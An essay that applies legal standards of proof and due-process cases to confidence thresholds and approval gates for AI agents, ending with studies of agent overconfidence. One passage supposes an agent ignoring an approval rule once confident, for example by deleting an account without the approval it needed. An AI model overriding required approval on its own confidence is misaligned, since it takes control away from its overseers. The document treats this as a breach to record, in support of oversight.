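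The proof paradox is that statistical evidence can make guilt very likely and still seem insufficient for a conviction. In a criminal version, 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard, and nothing shows which one did not take part. Each prisoner is 99 percent likely to be guilty, but convicting one on that figure alone seems wrong. Ross points out that this is puzzling because courts sometimes convict on the word of one eyewitness, even though eyewitnesses under stress are often unreliable.

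The best-known civil example concerns a pedestrian hit by a blue bus. In *Trial by Mathematics* (Tribe, 1971), the defendant runs four-fifths of the blue buses in town. The example comes from *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), where the defendant ran the only bus line chartered to use the street. The court accepted that the odds perhaps somewhat favoured the injured woman's claim, but ruled that this was not enough.

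One explanation is that a verdict needs evidence about the individual case. Tribe defends the bus ruling on this ground, but allows that someone who can explain why no better evidence exists may win on a strong enough statistic. Other writers argue that judging John by the crowd around him disrespects him as an individual who could have behaved differently from his neighbours. Ross notes that this argument is hard to apply to a bus company.

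Another explanation is sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it if it were false. If John had paid, the seat count would have been the same and the court would still have thought him 70 percent likely to be a gatecrasher. A witness who watched him climb the fence would probably have said something different if he had walked in through the gate. A related argument is about incentives. If the seat count is enough to make John liable, buying a ticket does nothing to protect him.

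Sensitivity is too strict as a test of each verdict. Suppose the police investigate impeccably and several honest witnesses all make the same mistake. It may be reasonable to convict, but the court's belief in guilt isn't sensitive, because the court holds it even though it is false. Defenders of sensitivity can reply that a method of proof only has to track the truth usually, but then they have to say how often is enough.

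Relative plausibility, a theory associated with the legal scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo, replaces the probability threshold with a comparison of explanations. In a civil case, the side with the better explanation of the evidence wins. If the organizers of an event sue John for getting in without paying, "John climbed the fence" and "John paid at the gate" explain his presence in the seats equally well, so the organizers haven't shown that their explanation is better. The theory fits how lawyers argue, but it still needs an account of what makes one explanation better, other than being more probable.

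Probabilists, who think proof requires only a high enough probability, can answer with cases where statistics seem sufficient. Ross describes an accident on a route where the Blue Company runs 75 percent of the buses and the Red Company runs the rest. Tyre marks match 90 percent of Blue buses and 5 percent of Red ones, and a hubcap on the road matches 96 percent of Blue buses and 2 percent of Red ones. The odds that the bus was Blue start at 3 to 1. If the two clues are independent, the tyre marks multiply those odds by 18 and the hubcap by 48, giving 2,592 to 1. Few people would refuse to hold the Blue Company liable, even though all of this evidence is statistical.

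The example is a weaker defence of bare statistics than it looks. The tyre marks and the hubcap came from the accident and would probably have been different if a Red bus had caused it, but the Blue Company's share of the route would still have been 75 percent. Tribe argues mathematically that a statistic that only describes the class a case belongs to can suggest the starting odds but can't refine them. In Kaplow's terms, such a statistic has a likelihood ratio of 1.

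In a better example from Ross, one company runs the only regular bus service in an area, and 1 in 10,000 buses there belongs to a private individual. A bus leaves a pedestrian unable to work, and there is no other evidence of whose bus it was. If a court refused to rely on the statistic, the victim would get no compensation. Courts have faced a similar problem with workers who breathed asbestos under several negligent employers and couldn't show whose fibres made them ill. The courts allowed statistics about exposure to establish liability. These decisions are hard to call unjust, so the objection to bare statistics can't hold in every case.

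An agent is in the rodeo organizers' position when it is confident only because most similar requests are harmless. Suppose the shop receives 1,000 emails asking it to change a supplier's bank details, of which 990 are genuine, and the agent is 99 percent confident in each one. It is perfectly calibrated, but it is as confident in the fraudulent emails as in the genuine ones. If a fraud costs $500 and a review that always detects fraud costs $5, the threshold for acting without review is 99 percent. The agent therefore makes all the changes, and the ten frauds cost $5,000, the same as reviewing every email.

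Now suppose the agent checks whether each of the 1,000 emails came from the address on file. About 2 percent of genuine emails and 90 percent of fraudulent ones come from a new address.

| Sender's address | Genuine | Fraudulent | Confidence | Cost under the 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On file | 970 | 1 | 99.9% | $500 for one fraud |
| New | 20 | 9 | 69% | $145 for 29 reviews |

The total falls from $5,000 to $645. For risky actions, a gate could therefore require at least one check that would probably give a different result if the action were wrong.

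If no such check exists, the base rate can still be reason enough to act. The discomfort about John comes largely from holding a person responsible, so it applies when an agent closes a customer's account for fraud but not when it changes a supplier's bank details.

### How much evidence lies behind a number

Two scores of 95 percent can rest on very different amounts of evidence. Suppose one agent has read only the customer's message about an $80 coffee machine, while another has also checked the order record, a photograph and the courier's report. Both are calibrated and report 95 percent. If a review costs $5, the threshold is 93.75 percent, so both may issue the refund. The expected loss is $4 in each case, and if neither agent could learn anything more, the difference in evidence wouldn't change the result of the cost formula.

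The difference between the two agents matters when they can gather more evidence. Suppose reading one more record costs 50 cents. The record has an 80 percent chance of raising the first agent's confidence to 99 percent and a 20 percent chance of lowering it to 79 percent, in which case the agent will escalate. Reading it reduces the agent's average cost from $4 to $2.14, including the lookup. The second agent's confidence would stay between 94.9 and 95.1 percent. It would issue the refund regardless, so it would waste the 50 cents.

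Kaplow reaches a similar conclusion about the early stages of a lawsuit, when a court decides whether to let a case continue. Continuing produces more evidence, but it costs money and burdens people who did nothing wrong. A single witness could settle some cases, while others would require an exhaustive search of a huge organization's documents. The court may therefore be right to drop a case with fairly strong evidence and continue one with weaker evidence, so no fixed likelihood ratio works for this decision. An agent's gate likewise cannot rely on p alone to choose between acting, looking further and escalating. It must also account for the cost of the next check and how far the result could move the score.

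Some laws try to include the amount of evidence in the standard itself. Jellema describes rules under which a court can commit someone to hospital only if it finds "beyond a reasonable doubt" that the person is "likely" to do substantial harm. Such a rule can be read as requiring a certain level of statistical confidence that the risk exceeds a threshold. For a particular risk-assessment tool, the legal scholar Vars calculated that a predicted risk of 65 percent is needed for 90 percent confidence that the true risk is above 50 percent.

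A shop could apply this idea to a new type of refund. If the agent got 19 of the first 20 right, its observed success rate is 95 percent, but a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 75 to 99.9 percent. With 1,900 right out of 2,000, the interval is about 94 to 96 percent. If the shop compared the bottom of the interval with its threshold, the agent would escalate the new refunds until it had a longer record.

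That caution costs money, because the true rate is as likely to be better than it looks as worse. For a $40 refund at 95 percent, a $5 review saves only $2 on average. But each review also adds a result to the log, which improves later decisions. Paying for this makes sense when thousands of similar refunds will follow, and much less sense for a type of action the agent will take twice.

The legal scholar Slobogin objects that a two-part standard can be a "sleight of hand", because it sounds demanding but permits a low probability. For example, a vendor could truthfully say it is 99 percent confident that its agent's actions are right more than 60 percent of the time, even though up to 40 percent of them might be wrong.

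### Tribe's case against numbers

A precise figure can make jurors overlook whatever the calculation left out. One of Tribe's examples is *People v. Collins*, a California robbery case. The prosecutor listed six features of the robbers, such as a partly yellow car and a woman with a ponytail, made up a frequency for each, and multiplied the frequencies together, although the features weren't independent. He told the jury that the chance of the defendants' innocence was one in 12 million. The California Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 1968. Even a correct figure would only have been the chance that a random couple matched the description. Among 24 million couples, about two would match, so either one would have roughly an even chance of being innocent.

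The same confusion can arise with DNA. Suppose the chance of a random match is one in ten million, and police find a suspect by searching a database and have no other evidence. In a country of 60 million people, about six innocent people would match as well as the culprit. If any of them could have committed the crime, the probability that the suspect is guilty, based on the match alone, is about 14 percent.

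Tribe worries more generally that numbers lead people to neglect whatever is hard to count. Two of his opponents, Finkelstein and Fairley, imagined a murder in which a palm print like the defendant's is on the knife. Other evidence makes him 25 percent likely to be the killer, and one person in a thousand has such a print. Bayes' theorem then gives a 99.7 percent probability that he is the killer. Tribe objects that the killer may have worn gloves or wiped the knife, and that someone may have framed the defendant. If each of these two possibilities has a 10 percent chance, the probability falls to about 75 percent. Nobody knows the real values, so a jury may well ignore them. Even the 99.7 percent figure would cover only whether the defendant used the knife, not whether he intended to kill.

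Both problems affect an agent's confidence score. A score based on order records may leave out the chance that someone has stolen the customer's password. Tribe observes that the most incriminating evidence may also be the most likely to be planted, and a fraudster has a similar reason to supply whatever raises the agent's score. The score may also measure the wrong thing, like the 0.97 that reflected only an agent's confidence in its deletion tool.

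Tribe's moral objections apply less widely. He argues that a jury that convicts while acknowledging a one-in-twenty doubt tells the defendant that it will knowingly risk sacrificing him for other people's safety. He limits this argument to criminal trials, perhaps only serious ones. He also argues that a trial is a ritual through which a community shows respect for the accused, and that formulas the public can't follow would weaken it. A customer waiting for a refund probably cares more about getting the money than about a ritual of respect.

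Tribe also objects that Kaplan's formula treats the harm of a wrongful conviction as fixed. People may think it worse to convict an innocent man on weak evidence than on evidence that seemed overwhelming. The harm then depends on the probability of guilt, and there may be no single threshold. A shop could face the same problem if customers forgive an error more readily when it was made after careful checks. The shop could include the lost trust in the error cost, but it would have to estimate how that cost changes with p.

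### Günther's defence

*Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* (Günther, 2026) argues that a judge should minimize the expected "justice cost" of a verdict. This cost is 0 for a correct verdict, because the defendant gets what he deserves. It is 1 for a wrongful acquittal and s for a wrongful conviction, where s grows with the severity of the undeserved punishment. The probability threshold for conviction is therefore s/(s + 1). If every three years in prison counts as one unit, a 30-year sentence for murder makes s equal to 10 and the threshold 91 percent. The maximum Dutch penalty for shoplifting gives a threshold of about 57 percent.

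Günther replies that Tribe and other critics of Kaplan assume correct convictions and correct acquittals can differ in value, which Günther's account of justice rules out. This protects the formula from their objection only if one accepts that account. The account also excludes the benefits of deterring crime, which are central for Kaplow. The thresholds also depend heavily on the choice of unit, which Günther offers only as an illustration. If each year in prison counted as one unit, the threshold would be about 97 percent for murder and 80 percent for shoplifting.

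A judge using Bayes' theorem also needs a starting probability of guilt. Günther derives it from the presumption of innocence and sets it at one minus the threshold. With a threshold of 90 percent, the judge starts at 10 percent and convicts only if the evidence is more than 81 times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if the defendant is innocent. Because the threshold is always above one half, the starting probability is always below the threshold, and a judge can never convict without evidence.

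This approach would make the agent escalate all 1,000 supplier emails. With a threshold of 99 percent, it would start by giving each email a 1 percent chance of being genuine, although the log shows that 99 percent are. Genuine emails are 9.8 times as likely as fraudulent ones to come from the address on file, but that evidence would raise the agent's confidence to only about 9 percent. The presumption of innocence is a principle about how a state should treat someone it may punish, not a forecast. An agent about to accuse a customer of fraud has some reason to adopt it, but for routine payments the agent should start from the rate in the log.

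Günther shows that decision theory can give a judge a complete rule, which answers the complaint that it leaves too much open. Tribe's practical worry remains, because a judge who forgets that someone may have planted the knife will still get the wrong answer, even with the correct formula. Günther also leaves the proof paradox for later work.

### Precise and vague standards

Numbers are especially hard to avoid with preventive sanctions, which restrict people because of crimes they might commit, since the evidence is a prediction. Jellema imagines a law that sends repeat violent offenders to a treatment facility for up to two years if they are "likely" to do serious harm. To find a threshold, he scores the four possible outcomes. He first treats failing to detain a dangerous person as ten times as bad as detaining a harmless one, which gives a threshold of about 10 percent. He considers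 that far too low, notices that the ten-to-one ratio came from comparing a killing with three days in hospital, and revises the scores to get a threshold of about 52 percent.

Moving back and forth between the scores and the result in this way is called reflective equilibrium. People may adjust the scores until they get the answer they wanted, but the method lets others see and challenge the assumptions. A shop manager could use it after finding that her cost estimates allow an agent to delete accounts at 60 percent confidence.

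The argument for a vague word like "likely" is that it lets the threshold vary from case to case. Jellema calculates that the right threshold for the sanction he examines could be 9 percent when a few days' detention might prevent a murder, and 91 percent when two years' detention might prevent a minor assault. A single number would be badly wrong in at least one of these cases.

The argument against stating a threshold in words is that people interpret the words for themselves. In one survey, judges put the threshold for short-term commitment to hospital anywhere from 1 to 56 percent. In a study of physical restraint in psychiatric hospitals, the median former patient considered one needless restraint as bad as 141 failures to restrain someone who needed it, while the median doctor considered one such failure as bad as seven needless restraints. Kaplan's formula, which sets the threshold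 from the relative harm of the two errors, gives 99.3 percent for the patients' answer and 12.5 percent for the doctors'. A rule to "restrain when likely" would hide this disagreement.

Jellema favours a compromise, either several precise standards for narrower groups of cases or a list of factors that judges should weigh. Precise standards are better for an agent. A threshold calculated from each refund's amount is flexible without being vague, and the operator can check afterwards whether the agent followed it.

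Labels such as "high risk" combine a prediction with someone's judgment of how bad each possible error would be. Jellema cites the risk-assessment tool HART, whose designers treated underestimating a person's risk as a worse error than overestimating it. A court that sees only the label may not know that the designers made this choice. Similarly, an agent that labels a deletion "low risk" may have applied a threshold that the shop never chose. The gate should receive the probability and the possible loss as separate numbers.

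## Approval before the act or review after it

The loss from a wrong action depends partly on whether anyone can correct it. Suppose the shop's agent lists a $400 coffee machine at $40 while updating prices. If the price stays up all weekend, the shop loses $1,000. If a staff member notices within the hour, she can restore the price and apologize to one or two buyers, at a cost of $20.

Let v be the probability that someone notices a wrong action in time, and u the cost of undoing it. The effective error cost is

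v·u + (1 − v)c_w

If v is 95 percent, the expected cost of an error is $69, made up of $19 for errors that staff undo and $50 for errors they miss. If a review costs $5 and nobody can undo a wrong price, the confidence threshold for acting without approval is 99.5 percent. With the expected error cost at $69, the threshold falls to 1 − 5/69, or about 93 percent.

Someone has to do the noticing, and she has to look at the right prices as well as the wrong ones. If the later check costs k for each action, the agent should act first when

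k + (1 − p)(v·u + (1 − v)c_w) ≤ c_e

A later check can be cheaper than a prior review because nobody is waiting for it and a staff member can look over fifty prices at once. A check that costs $1 per price raises the threshold from about 93 to about 94 percent. If it cost $5, as much as the prior review, the agent would gain nothing by acting first unless it was certain to be right. Above about 99.9 percent confidence, even a $1 check costs more than it saves, so the shop should leave the price unchecked.

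| v | Effective error cost | τ if the later check is free | τ if it costs $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $20 | 75% | 80% |
| 99% | $29.80 | 83% | 87% |
| 95% | $69 | 93% | 94% |
| 90% | $118 | 96% | 97% |
| 50% | $510 | 99.0% | 99.2% |

These thresholds assume that a prior review would catch every error. Suppose the same staff member would do either check and would overlook half of all wrong prices each time. In a later check, she would notice at most 47.5 percent of them in time. Comparing that check with a perfect prior review gives a threshold of 99.3 percent. But she would also miss half the errors in a prior review, and those errors cost the same either way. Allowing for that lowers the threshold to about 88 percent.

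The shop will struggle to measure v, because its log contains only the errors that someone noticed. If the log contains 19 corrected prices, staff may have missed one other wrong price or 19 others. Complaints don't help much, because customers report only the prices that are too high. As with the catch rate, the shop could estimate v by planting a few errors, on products that customers can't see. It should also test whether it can undo changes, because a backup that nobody has restored may not work.

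### Acting first and hearing the appeal later

Reversing an action can also leave much of the harm in place. By 1968, New York City could stop a family's welfare payments after a review on paper. The recipient had seven days to ask a higher official to review the case and could send a written statement, but had no right to appear in person or question witnesses. A full hearing came only after the payments had stopped. A family that won got back all the money wrongly withheld, but had gone without it until then.

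In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the city had to offer a hearing before it cut off anyone's welfare benefits. Paying the benefits later couldn't repair the damage, because a wrongful cut-off might take away "the very means by which to live while he waits". The justices added that someone who has to spend his days looking for food is less able to fight the welfare office. The mistake therefore makes its own correction less likely, which lowers v. An AI agent that wrongly locks a customer out of her account also makes correction less likely if she has to log in to complain.

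The city had to give its reasons before the hearing, let the recipient argue in person and question witnesses, and have an impartial official decide. It didn't have to hold a full trial or provide a lawyer.

Six years later, *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) went the other way on disability benefits. A state agency had asked Eldridge about his health in a questionnaire, consulted his doctors and told him it was planning to stop his payments. He replied in writing, and the agency stopped them. He could have a hearing afterwards, with back pay if he won, but the whole process took more than a year. The Court ruled that this was enough, and set out three factors for deciding how much process someone is due:

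- the private interest that the official action affects
- the risk of a mistaken decision under the existing procedure, and the probable value of extra safeguards
- the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that extra safeguards would take

On the private interest, the majority reasoned that disability benefits don't depend on poverty, so someone who loses them may have savings or a working spouse, and may qualify for other aid. On the risk of error, it thought an oral hearing would add less than in welfare cases, because disability decisions depend mostly on written medical reports, while welfare decisions often depend on whether a witness is telling the truth. On the burden, the government would have to pay for more hearings and keep paying benefits in the meantime, and would recover little from people who lost.

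Justice Brennan's dissent called the majority's view of the harm speculative. Eldridge had lost his home to foreclosure and his furniture to repossession, and he, his wife and their children were sleeping in one bed. Back pay would not have returned the house. The majority answered that procedures have to suit typical cases rather than rare exceptions, but it had no figures on how rare such cases were.

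The parties' figures on mistakes show why v is hard to estimate. Their reversal rates ranged from 58.6 percent of decisions that people appealed after a first reconsideration to 3.3 percent of all denials. The lower figure left out mistakes that reconsideration had already fixed, and including them brought the overall rate to 12.2 percent. None of these rates could include people who wrongly lost their benefits and never appealed.

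The three factors contain the same quantities as the condition for escalating to an imperfect reviewer, d(1 − p)c_w > c_e. The private interest corresponds to the error cost c_w, the risk of a mistake to 1 − p, the value of a safeguard to the catch rate d, and the burden to the review cost c_e. But the Court applied the factors to a whole class of decisions, and said that financial cost alone can't determine whether a safeguard is required.

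An operator can borrow the test for constitutional due process, although it binds only governments. Suppose an online marketplace's agent proposes suspending a seller because it is 90 percent sure she is shipping counterfeit watches. If she is honest, she will lose $2,000 in sales before her appeal succeeds. Hearing from her first would prevent three in four mistaken suspensions, which is worth 0.10 × 0.75 × $2,000, or $150. But it would also take $20 of staff time and two days, during which a counterfeiter would take another $300 from buyers. The expected cost of $20 + 0.90 × $300, or $290, exceeds the $150 benefit, so the marketplace should suspend her before hearing from her.

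If the seller lives on these sales and would lose $10,000 and her flat if suspended, hearing from her first is worth $750, and the marketplace should wait. If the evidence is a customs report that she could rarely overturn, hearing from her would reveal only one mistake in ten. Hearing from her is then worth $100, even if she would lose just as much, and the marketplace should act. The calculation depends on counting the seller's loss, which would never appear in the marketplace's own accounts.

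### Why a search needs a warrant

American law requires police to get an official's approval, in the form of a warrant, before they search a home. This requirement doesn't vary from case to case, however sure the police are.

Revenue agents in Brooklyn looked through a window and saw Frank Agnello hand over packages during a cocaine sale. They arrested everyone involved. Some of the agents then went to Agnello's home, several blocks away, searched it without a warrant and found a can of cocaine in his bedroom. In *Agnello v. United States* (1925), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the search was illegal and reversed his conviction. The Court said that belief that something is in a house, "however well founded", doesn't justify searching it without a warrant.

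A warrant requires only probable cause, one of the weaker standards of proof. An officer with a warrant and a moderate suspicion may therefore enter a house, while an officer who is nearly certain but has no warrant may not. Confidence and approval are separate conditions, and having more of one doesn't make up for lacking the other.

The agents were right about the cocaine, but that didn't help them. An operator who judged unapproved actions only by their results would have approved of what they did. If an AI agent deletes an account without the approval it needed, the operator should record a breach even if the customer turns out to have wanted the deletion. Otherwise the agent will follow the approval rule only until it is confident enough to ignore it, which is what a confidence threshold would have allowed.

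The Fourth Amendment also requires a warrant to describe the place to search and the things to seize, and the officer has to swear to facts, not just a belief. Approvals for agents could borrow both requirements. Permission to delete one account shouldn't cover other accounts or the backups. A request should also include the facts behind it, because "99 percent confident" alone gives the approver only the agent's own estimate to judge.

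### When waiting does harm

The rule for vehicles is different. In *Carroll v. United States*, decided the same year as *Agnello*, the Court allowed officers with probable cause to search a car for illegal liquor without a warrant, because the car could be driven away before they got one. Agnello's house, by contrast, could not be moved, and he was in custody. Later courts have also let police enter homes without a warrant in some emergencies.

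For a similar reason, officials may sometimes act first and hold the hearing later. A footnote in *Goldberg* lists examples, including the seizure of food unfit to eat and of mislabelled vitamins. People might have eaten the food before a hearing was over.

An agent can be in the same position. Suppose one monitors a bakery's cold store and finds the temperature rising at 3 a.m., while the manager is asleep. If the fault is real, $20,000 of stock will spoil within the hour. Calling an emergency engineer costs $400, which would be wasted on a false alarm. The agent should make the call whenever the probability of a real fault is above about 2 percent. If a rule required the manager's approval for all spending, the bakery would lose its stock when the fault was real.

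Fraudsters can also abuse an emergency exception, since they routinely claim that a payment is urgent. The trigger should therefore be something like a thermometer reading or an unanswered phone call, which a program can check and a stranger's email can't easily change, rather than the agent's or a customer's sense of urgency. The exception should also cover only what can't wait. If a refrigerator fails at 3 a.m., the agent may need to call the engineer right away, but it can wait until the manager wakes up to order a replacement.

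### Approval at any confidence

The sample rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* works like a warrant requirement because it escalates every irreversible action. Several arguments support such a rule, some better than others, although it looks like a mistake on the cost formula alone, which implies that some level of confidence should always be enough.

One argument for requiring approval however confident the agent is says that predicting a person would give permission isn't the same as having it. A neighbour who is 99 percent sure you would lend him your car still has to ask. This seems right for cars and for account deletions, but people leave a lot of permission unspoken. A customer who asks for a refund has agreed to let the agent look up her order, even if she never mentioned it. To work out how far unspoken permission goes, the agent has to estimate a probability again. The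 argument therefore supports a fixed approval requirement only for actions that people expect to be asked about.

The argument from unknown costs is harder to answer. If a review costs $5 and a wrong deletion could cost anywhere from $1,000 to $1 million, the threshold could be anywhere from 99.5 to 99.9995 percent. The upper figure allows one error in 200,000 deletions. To be 95 percent confident that the agent was that reliable, the shop would need to see about 600,000 deletions without a mistake. Few shops will ever delete that many accounts, so most could not check whether an agent meets such a high threshold.

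Attackers are another reason to require approval before the act, because they write some of what the agent reads. In the earlier example of emails about suppliers' bank details, a check of the sender's address caught nine frauds in ten. A fraudster who breaks into a supplier's own mailbox will pass that check, and the agent will be 99.9 percent confident that the fraudulent request is genuine. A rule that someone must phone the supplier before any change doesn't depend on the agent's confidence, but it works only if the person calls a number the shop already had. If the person just reads the same email and clicks "approve", fooling both her and the agent may not be much harder than fooling the agent alone.

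Someone must be accountable for a serious act, but this is the weakest argument for approving each action separately, because a manager can be accountable for a rule as well as for a decision. When a reviewer approves nearly everything, their signature mostly serves to establish who gets the blame.

The main objection to fixed approval is that it wastes attention and hides how the cost of approval compares with the cost of an error. Suppose the agent changes 10,000 prices a year and gets 99.9 percent of them right. Approving every change costs $50,000 and stops at most 10 errors, so it is worthwhile only if an error costs at least $5,000. If an error costs $1,000, the shop wastes at least $40,000 a year and attention that its staff need for riskier cases. The majority in *Mathews* similarly argued that protecting people who probably don't qualify for a benefit may leave less public money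 for those who do.

This objection is strong against approval rules for common actions but weak against rules for rare ones. A shop that deletes 20 accounts a month can have a person approve every deletion for $100 a month. If the agent gets 99.9 percent of them right, the shop pays $5,000 for each error it stops, but there is only about one error every four years. Many managers would pay that to protect a customer's ten years of photographs, though they should calculate the cost before agreeing to it.

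Sometimes the operator can avoid the dispute by changing the action. Instead of deleting an account, the agent could hide it for 30 days and delete it only if the customer doesn't come back. A wrong decision is then easy to reverse for a month, and the case for prior approval applies only to customers who are unlikely to log in during that time. But this doesn't work for every action. An agent can't take back an email once someone has read it, and keeping an account for another month may be wrong if the customer asked the shop to erase her data.

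### Human oversight in European Union law

The EU has two main rules on human oversight of automated systems, and neither sets a confidence threshold. One is Article 14 of the 2024 AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems, including those that screen job applicants, assess people's credit or help authorities decide who gets welfare. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, guard against trusting it too much, override or reverse its output, and stop it. The amount of oversight depends on the risk, the context and how autonomous the system is.

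Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. It comes closest for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage to a database. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with an exemption for some police and border uses. An agent that helped a city cut off welfare payments would fall under Article 14, but the article alone doesn't specify whether a person must step in before or after the payments stop.

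Article 14 doesn't yet apply to high-risk systems. Under a 2026 amendment, the rules apply to standalone systems, such as those for hiring and credit, from 2 December 2027 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026), and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards companies need weren't ready, and by October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the oversight duties for standalone systems are unchanged but start 16 months later than planned. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), who thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment mostly bought time.

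The other rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This would normally cover an agent's decision to refuse someone credit, but probably not a decision to refund a kettle. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) describes the article as a prohibition with limited exceptions.

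Article 22's exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorized by law, or made with her explicit consent. A system's high confidence isn't an exception. When the exception is a contract or consent, she can still demand human intervention, give her side and contest the decision. Article 22 therefore requires a person in the decision by default, but often allows review afterwards when an exception applies. European data protection authorities advise that human involvement has to be meaningful, so reviewers who approve whatever they see may not be enough, but the authorities don't specify what share of errors a reviewer must catch.

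Article 22 remains in force as of December 2026, but it may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. EDRi objected that this would weaken the prohibition. The member states' first compromise draft appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position on the package in October 2026. Talks can begin once the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects in February 2027.

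## How far an agent's confidence can be trusted

The threshold formulas assume calibrated confidence, and an overconfident agent's mistakes can cost several times what its scores imply. Suppose an agent assigns 95 percent confidence to each refund in a batch of $100 refunds, but only 70 percent of them are right. Its scores imply an expected loss of $5 per refund, but the actual expected loss is $30. If a review costs $5, the gate lets every refund through, and the shop loses an average of $25 more per refund than it would have with a competent reviewer.

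To find how many times larger an agent's expected loss from errors is than it reports, divide its true error rate by its stated one. An agent that says 95 percent and is right 70 percent of the time has six times the expected loss it reports (30/5). So does an agent that says 99 percent and is right 94 percent of the time, although its confidence is off by only 5 points instead of 25. Small overstatements therefore matter most near the top of the scale, where the thresholds lie for actions where mistakes do the most harm.

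### Where the number comes from

The simplest method is to ask the model for a number between 0 and 100 along with its proposed action. This takes almost no extra effort and works with any model, but the number is just more generated text, and models tend to pick one near the top of the scale. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test of question-answering agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98 percent confidence on average and was right about 82 percent of the time, so its error rate was about nine times what its stated confidence implied. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on a narrow task, guessing an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. Average confidence differed reliably between models,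 so the number depended mostly on which model produced it.

A second source is the probability a language model computes for each token, a word or part of a word, that it writes. Token probabilities work well when the whole answer is a single token. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, the content-moderation study, models answered with one digit, and on text that digit's probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.91. Token probabilities work much less well for longer output. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) found that CodeLlama, an older coding model, gave its tokens an average probability of 0.962 in programs that passed their tests and 0.956 in programs that failed. Most of a program is predictable whether or not it works. The same is probably true of a tool call, which can contain a wrong order number in an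 otherwise ordinary command.

Instead of asking the model how confident it is, a shop can measure how often the model's proposals agree. It has the model propose an action ten times without carrying any of them out, and if nine proposals refund the same order, the confidence is 90 percent. Proposals should be compared by meaning, so that "refund order 118" and "return $40 for the kettle" count as the same one. Ten samples cost about ten times as much as one. The method catches only mistakes that vary between attempts. If the returns policy in the agent's files is out of date, all ten proposals may be wrong in the same way.

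Researchers can also predict an agent's success from its model's internal activity, the long lists of numbers that the network computes as it works. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, recorded these lists at each action an agent took, averaged them over the task, compressed the result to 64 numbers and fitted a simple statistical model to predict success. For a 14-billion-parameter model working on Linux commands, this method had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.63 for token probabilities. Across three small open models and three kinds of task, a method based on internal activity was always best at ranking successes above failures.

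*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that a model's internal activity contains a better estimate of its accuracy than the number it states. Adjusting the stated number to match that estimate improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. But companies that use a closed model can't see its internal activity. Another limitation is that Mammen and colleagues averaged over whole tasks, while a gate needs a score before the next action runs.

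The remaining method is to train a separate model on a log of past actions to predict which new ones will go wrong. It can use any of the signals above, but someone must first label the logged actions as right or wrong. A simpler, related method looks up how similar past tasks ended. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), this gave AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.85 on a set of programming tasks, better than a trained checker that examined the finished code. On simulated phone and computer apps, where failed attempts often show no obvious errors, it averaged 0.86, compared with 0.72 for asking the model how confident it is.

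### One hundred programming tasks

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents estimate their own chances of success on long tasks. They randomly chose 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of real software problems whose solutions change 107 lines across four files on average. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted every task, and the researchers used hidden tests to check whether each solution worked.

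At different stages, a fresh copy of the same model estimated the agent's chance of success. Before the work, it could read the task and the code but not run or change anything. During the work, it saw the agent's progress when a quarter, half and three quarters of the steps were done. Afterwards, it saw the finished patch (the proposed change to the code). In a final variant, it was instructed to look for bugs in the patch before estimating.

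| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

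All three models predicted a success rate at least twice the actual one, and their estimates after the work barely separated good patches from bad ones. Seeing the patch seems, if anything, to have made the ranking worse, since the AUROC was lower after the work than before it for all three models. But with 100 tasks the intervals are wide (0.46 to 0.70 for GPT after the work), and none of the differences is statistically significant. In one task, a change to a web browser's dark mode, the model estimated a 45 percent chance of success beforehand because it might get the name of a required setting wrong. It raised the estimate to 82 percent after seeing a plausible patch, which failed.

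Confidence estimates fell as the work went on. By the three-quarter mark, Claude's average estimate was 17 percent, below its true success rate. A gate triggered by falling confidence would have helped little, because confidence fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on those that failed.

The instruction to look for bugs helped, though its effect varied by model. On one task, a reviewer with the ordinary instructions gave a one-line fix, which later failed, an 85 percent chance of working. The reviewer told to look for bugs traced the new data through the program, found that another part dropped it, and gave the fix 25 percent. For Gemini and Claude, looking for bugs lowered the estimates for bad patches more than for good ones, which makes it easier to separate them with a threshold, although the difference could be chance. For GPT, it lowered both by about the same amount. Looking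 for bugs roughly doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52, which is still cheap compared with a programmer's time.

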